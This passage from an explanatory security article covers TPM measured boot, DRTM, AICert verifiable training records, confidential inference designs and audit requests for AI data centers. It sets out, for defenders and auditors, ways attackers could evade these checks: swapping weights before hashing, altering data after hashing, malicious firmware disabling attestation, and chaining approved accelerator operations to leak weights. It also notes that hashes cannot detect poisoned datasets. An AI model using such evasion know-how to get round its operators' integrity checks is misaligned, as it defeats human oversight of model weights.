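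Servers may also be able to renew their measurements without a full restart. With a dynamic root of trust for measurement (DRTM), the processor puts itself into a known state while the machine is running, then measures and starts a chosen program. The Proof of Cloud design relies on Intel's version of DRTM. The role in Anthropic's August 2026 job advertisement, *Platform Security Engineer, DRTM / Secure Launch*, includes designing a way to start and relaunch DRTM sessions on the machines that train and serve its models.

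A relaunch would probably still interrupt the training job, though for less time than a full boot. It also doesn't remove every older program. The advertisement lists further work to isolate firmware that keeps running alongside the operating system. Like a restart, a relaunch measures the software at one moment.

Short-lived credentials limit what an intruder can do with old evidence. If a node's storage credential expires after an hour, a stolen copy used elsewhere stops working within that hour. An intruder on the node can still renew the credential because the registers look normal. But once another monitoring system raises an alarm, the operator can refuse the next renewal, which cuts the node off within the hour.

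The credential service can also enforce a maximum time since boot. A standard TPM quote contains a restart counter, so the service can record when it first received a quote from a node's current boot and stop renewing credentials after, say, seven days. For a month-long run, a reasonable arrangement is hourly credentials, monitoring from outside the node and a weekly restart right after a checkpoint. Nodes that many users can access or that run code from outside the company should be restarted more often.

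### Adding data, code and weights to the record

A TPM accepts a hash of any data, so software can also use it to record a training job's inputs and outputs. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents a proof of concept called AICert, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, and the startup Mithril Security.

They wanted to let outsiders check a developer's claims about how it trained a model. Repeating the training doesn't settle the matter, because the same code and data can produce different weights each time, and large training runs are too expensive to repeat. The evidence therefore has to come from the original run. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains how AICert collects it:

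1. The VM starts from a fixed image that anyone can inspect, and measured boot records the software.
2. AICert downloads the base model and the other inputs, hashes them and adds the hashes to PCR14.
3. It fine-tunes the model, which means training an existing model further on new data.
4. It hashes the resulting weights and adds the hashes to PCR8.
5. It requests a quote of the registers, signed with a key that the cloud provider vouches for.
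6. A user runs AICert's verification function, which compares the software measurements with known values.

The last step doesn't check the data or the weights. AICert has no known values for PCR8, PCR14 and PCR15, so the user has to compare them with hashes of the files they expect. On an image that starts through GRUB, PCR8 may also contain the kernel command line, and the user would then have to replay the log to separate it from the file hashes.

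Mithril Security mentions SHA-1 hashes for some inputs, but since 2017 researchers have been able to prepare two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest data supplier could use such a pair to show an auditor one file and train on the other, so a new system should use SHA-256 throughout.

The TPM receives one set of hashes before the training job and another afterwards, but it doesn't observe the training itself. The only reason to believe that the inputs produced the weights is that the measured software controlled the VM throughout the job. An intruder who takes over the VM during the job can replace the weights just before AICert hashes them. If the data is on a writable disk, the intruder can also change it after AICert hashes it but before the training program reads it. A read-only filesystem with a root hash prevents the second attack.

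The image must also block other programs from accessing the TPM. Any program with access could add the hash of unrelated weights to PCR8, and the TPM would sign the result.

A month-long run would need a chain of such records. If the training company made one for every hourly checkpoint, a 30-day run would have 720. Each record would list the hashes of the previous checkpoint, the data used in that hour, the code and the new checkpoint. If someone replaces checkpoint 400 in storage, record 401 will list the replacement's hash as its starting point, which won't match the output hash in record 400. An auditor can find the mismatch without repeating any training.

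AICert doesn't go this far. Aguirre and Millet limit it to fine-tuning on Azure with publicly available data and leave training from scratch to later work. No third party had audited it when they published. On a cluster, someone would also have to combine TPM evidence from every node that took part, including any that failed and were replaced.

Even a complete chain wouldn't show that the model is safe. If the dataset contains poisoned examples, a matching hash confirms only that the same poisoned dataset was used. Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that the project doesn't detect poisoned models or datasets. This contradicts their earlier statement that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but it is correct, because a hash can be matched without knowing what the data teaches the model.

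Weights can also be wrong without an attack. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip gives an incorrect result and reports no error. The record would contain the correct hash of the damaged weights. Detecting the corruption requires testing the hardware and repeating calculations.

AICert's record also includes the amount of computation used, which a regulator might want to know. The training software itself supplies this figure, so the figure is only as reliable as that software.

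The records are most useful when someone later finds a problem. If investigators identify a poisoned file, they can search the records for its hash and find every model trained on it. A customer can also check that the model in use is the one an auditor tested. Without this check, a developer could submit one model for testing and deploy another.

### What AI developers have published

Google and Microsoft, which build AI models as well as cloud services, have published the host designs described earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI have revealed less, and much of it is in job advertisements, which show what a company wants to build but may not have yet.

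Anthropic's ASL-3 report says the company added more than 100 controls, but boot integrity on training hosts isn't among the main ones it describes. The hardware measures it names are buying from vetted suppliers and managing employees' laptops. The report doesn't list every control, so the omission is only weak evidence that boot checks were missing. The ASL-3 standard also excludes state attackers who specifically target the company, and they are among the most likely to tamper with firmware.

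A month later, the company published a design that does depend on measured boot. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) and Anthropic's accompanying post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, discuss how to serve a model while keeping weights and prompts encrypted almost everywhere. In the post's design, only a small loader program, running in its own VM, can decrypt data and pass it to the accelerator. A TPM measures the loader's boot, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the evidence passes.

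Keeping the loader small lets the rest of the serving software change often without a new security review. The loader runs only programs signed by an internal build system, which requires review by several engineers. In this design, Anthropic relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the buildings, because standard methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators weren't mature. Anthropic called the work early research and didn't promise to deploy it.

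Anthropic's interest in host security grew in 2026 as it began to run more physical servers itself. In October, it added platform security and data center security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, citing its bare-metal deployments and its own data center construction. It aims to make most of the listed security improvements by July 2027. The public roadmap omits some information to avoid helping attackers.

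Anthropic's job advertisements are more specific about the technology. *Platform Hardware Security* covers secure boot for CPUs, BMCs, network switches and other devices, and says security controls must not slow training. *Security Software Engineer, Platform Integration* describes a system that would place workloads only on machines that pass attestation. The engineer would also have to verify that hardware debugging is off and that machines are connected as planned. Checking the connections could address the gap left by GPU reports that don't cover the switches' routing.

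OpenAI describes a similar aim in *Security Engineer, Host Assurance*, a 2026 job advertisement. The company says its Host Assurance team establishes trust in bare-metal servers before they can run any work. The job includes giving machines their identities, comparing delivered firmware with the supplier's claims, and detecting later changes. OpenAI doesn't say in the advertisement how many servers already go through these checks.

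Anthropic's *Previous goals* says that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training to sabotage the company's work or use the model for their own purposes. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that checks whether outputs in its live service come from a specific set of weights. The company also signs all internal traffic of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and the signatures have caught one very rare, harmless fault. This approach checks the running service, so it could reveal a change made long after boot.

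Full confidential computing has had lower priority. In February 2026, Anthropic's candidate projects included a study of whether confidential computing was feasible for all model research and development, but the company then chose two others, output verification and a small-scale test of extreme security practices.

### Boot integrity or access control first

Thiergart and colleagues argue that an attacker who can change an accelerator's firmware can disable memory isolation, attestation and encryption, the mechanisms meant to keep the attacker out. This is the case for treating boot integrity as a necessary base for security. The Trusted Computing Group calls attestation the foundation for secure operations at the scale of today's AI infrastructure. It has an interest in this view because it writes the TPM standard, but the technical point is sound.

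One argument for spending the money on access control instead is that boot checks stop only one of the seven cases, and the other six need other controls. Known intruders on AI machines have used open ports and exposed keys, and no public case involves a compromised boot on a training host. Firmware security also requires specialists, who are scarce, and attestation failures can stop an entire cluster. The ASL-3 report reflects similar priorities, since its main controls cover people's access, software on employee devices and outbound data.

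Some access controls work even if a host's firmware is malicious, so security doesn't depend entirely on a verified boot. For example, a bandwidth limit on a separate network device still slows the theft of a model from a compromised server. The limit doesn't help against an attacker who wants to alter the model, because sabotage requires little outbound traffic.

How much work to put into boot integrity therefore depends mostly on who might attack and who owns the servers. For a company that rents VMs and worries mainly about criminals, Secure Boot and the provider's boot monitoring take little work and are worth turning on. After that, tighter permissions and limits on outbound traffic will probably reduce risk more per hour of work than a custom attestation system. A company that runs its own bare-metal servers has no provider to check the host for it. If it also expects state attackers,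 firmware and device attestation are essential, and it has to plan for them before buying the hardware.

Releasing keys through attestation serves both purposes, because a host can then access the weights only after a verified boot. It is a good next step for companies that already control who can edit their key policies.

### What an auditor should ask for

The SL5 draft offers specific requirements for accelerators in the isolated networks where a developer keeps its most sensitive weights. They extend numbered controls in NIST's general security catalog, SP 800-53:

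- **SI-7(9), boot verification:** The accelerator must check its own boot from a hardware root of trust and store the measurements so that a remote verifier can examine them.
- **SI-7(10), firmware protection:** The accelerator must accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and must reject anything else even if an attacker fully controls the host.
- **SI-7(15), code authentication:** The accelerator must verify a signature on all code before running it, including the small programs that perform individual calculations. The operator must also verify attestation continuously and keep tamper-evident logs.

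NVIDIA's boot ROM and signed reports cover much of the first two requirements. SI-7(10) doesn't mention old firmware with a valid signature, so an auditor should also ask for a minimum version.

SI-7(15) is much harder to meet. A compromised host might combine approved operations harmfully, for example by using one to gather weights in a buffer and another to send the buffer out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or allowing only larger combined programs that someone has checked for leaks. They say current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent harmful combinations, so an auditor should be skeptical of a claim of full compliance.

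Guo and Tomlinson add recommendations for the whole data center. They note that traditional audits examine a system at one moment, while AI systems change constantly. They call for automatic, real-time logs and for records that trace data from its arrival to its effect on a model's weights. They also want a person to give final approval for critical actions, such as moving a model into production. Their draft was open for comment until late September 2026, so the final wording may differ.

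Together with the weaknesses described in earlier sections, these documents suggest the following requests:

| Ask for | A good answer includes |
|---|---|
| Component list | Every CPU, GPU, network card and BMC, with expected measurements, a minimum firmware version and evidence that debugging is off |
| Verifier's policy | The registers it compares, the source of the expected values, and the people who can change them |
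| Live test | An altered image that starts while the auditor watches and doesn't receive the key |
| Restart dates | The last restart of every node and the maximum age allowed |
| Attestation history | Several months of passes, failures and baseline resets, with the reason for each reset |
| Signing records | The holders of the signing keys and the reviewers of each code change |
| Training records | Hashes of data, code and checkpoints, and the results of data screening |
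| Access list | Every person, service and AI agent that can read the weights, with approvals and outbound limits |
| Provider's statement | The checks on the host, who performs them, and which results the customer can obtain |

The live test deserves the most attention, because a verifier that approves everything produces the same clean history as one that works. The auditor, not the operator, should choose which nodes to examine. To prevent an administrator from rewriting past failures undetected, the operator can link log entries with hashes, as a PCR does, and regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company.

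A customer on an ordinary cloud VM can't answer every request, especially those about the BMC and the host. The auditor should record the unanswered ones as matters of trust in the provider, not as passed.

Outsiders may eventually get direct evidence about a whole data center. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining attestation from individual chips with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable records of physical access. A developer could then prove to a regulator at any time that it meets security requirements, ideally without revealing its weights or code. Aarne says that many of the parts exist but that regulators can't require such a system until there are precise standards for it. Until then, an audit report should name the components, registers and dates it covers, so that readers know what "passed" means.
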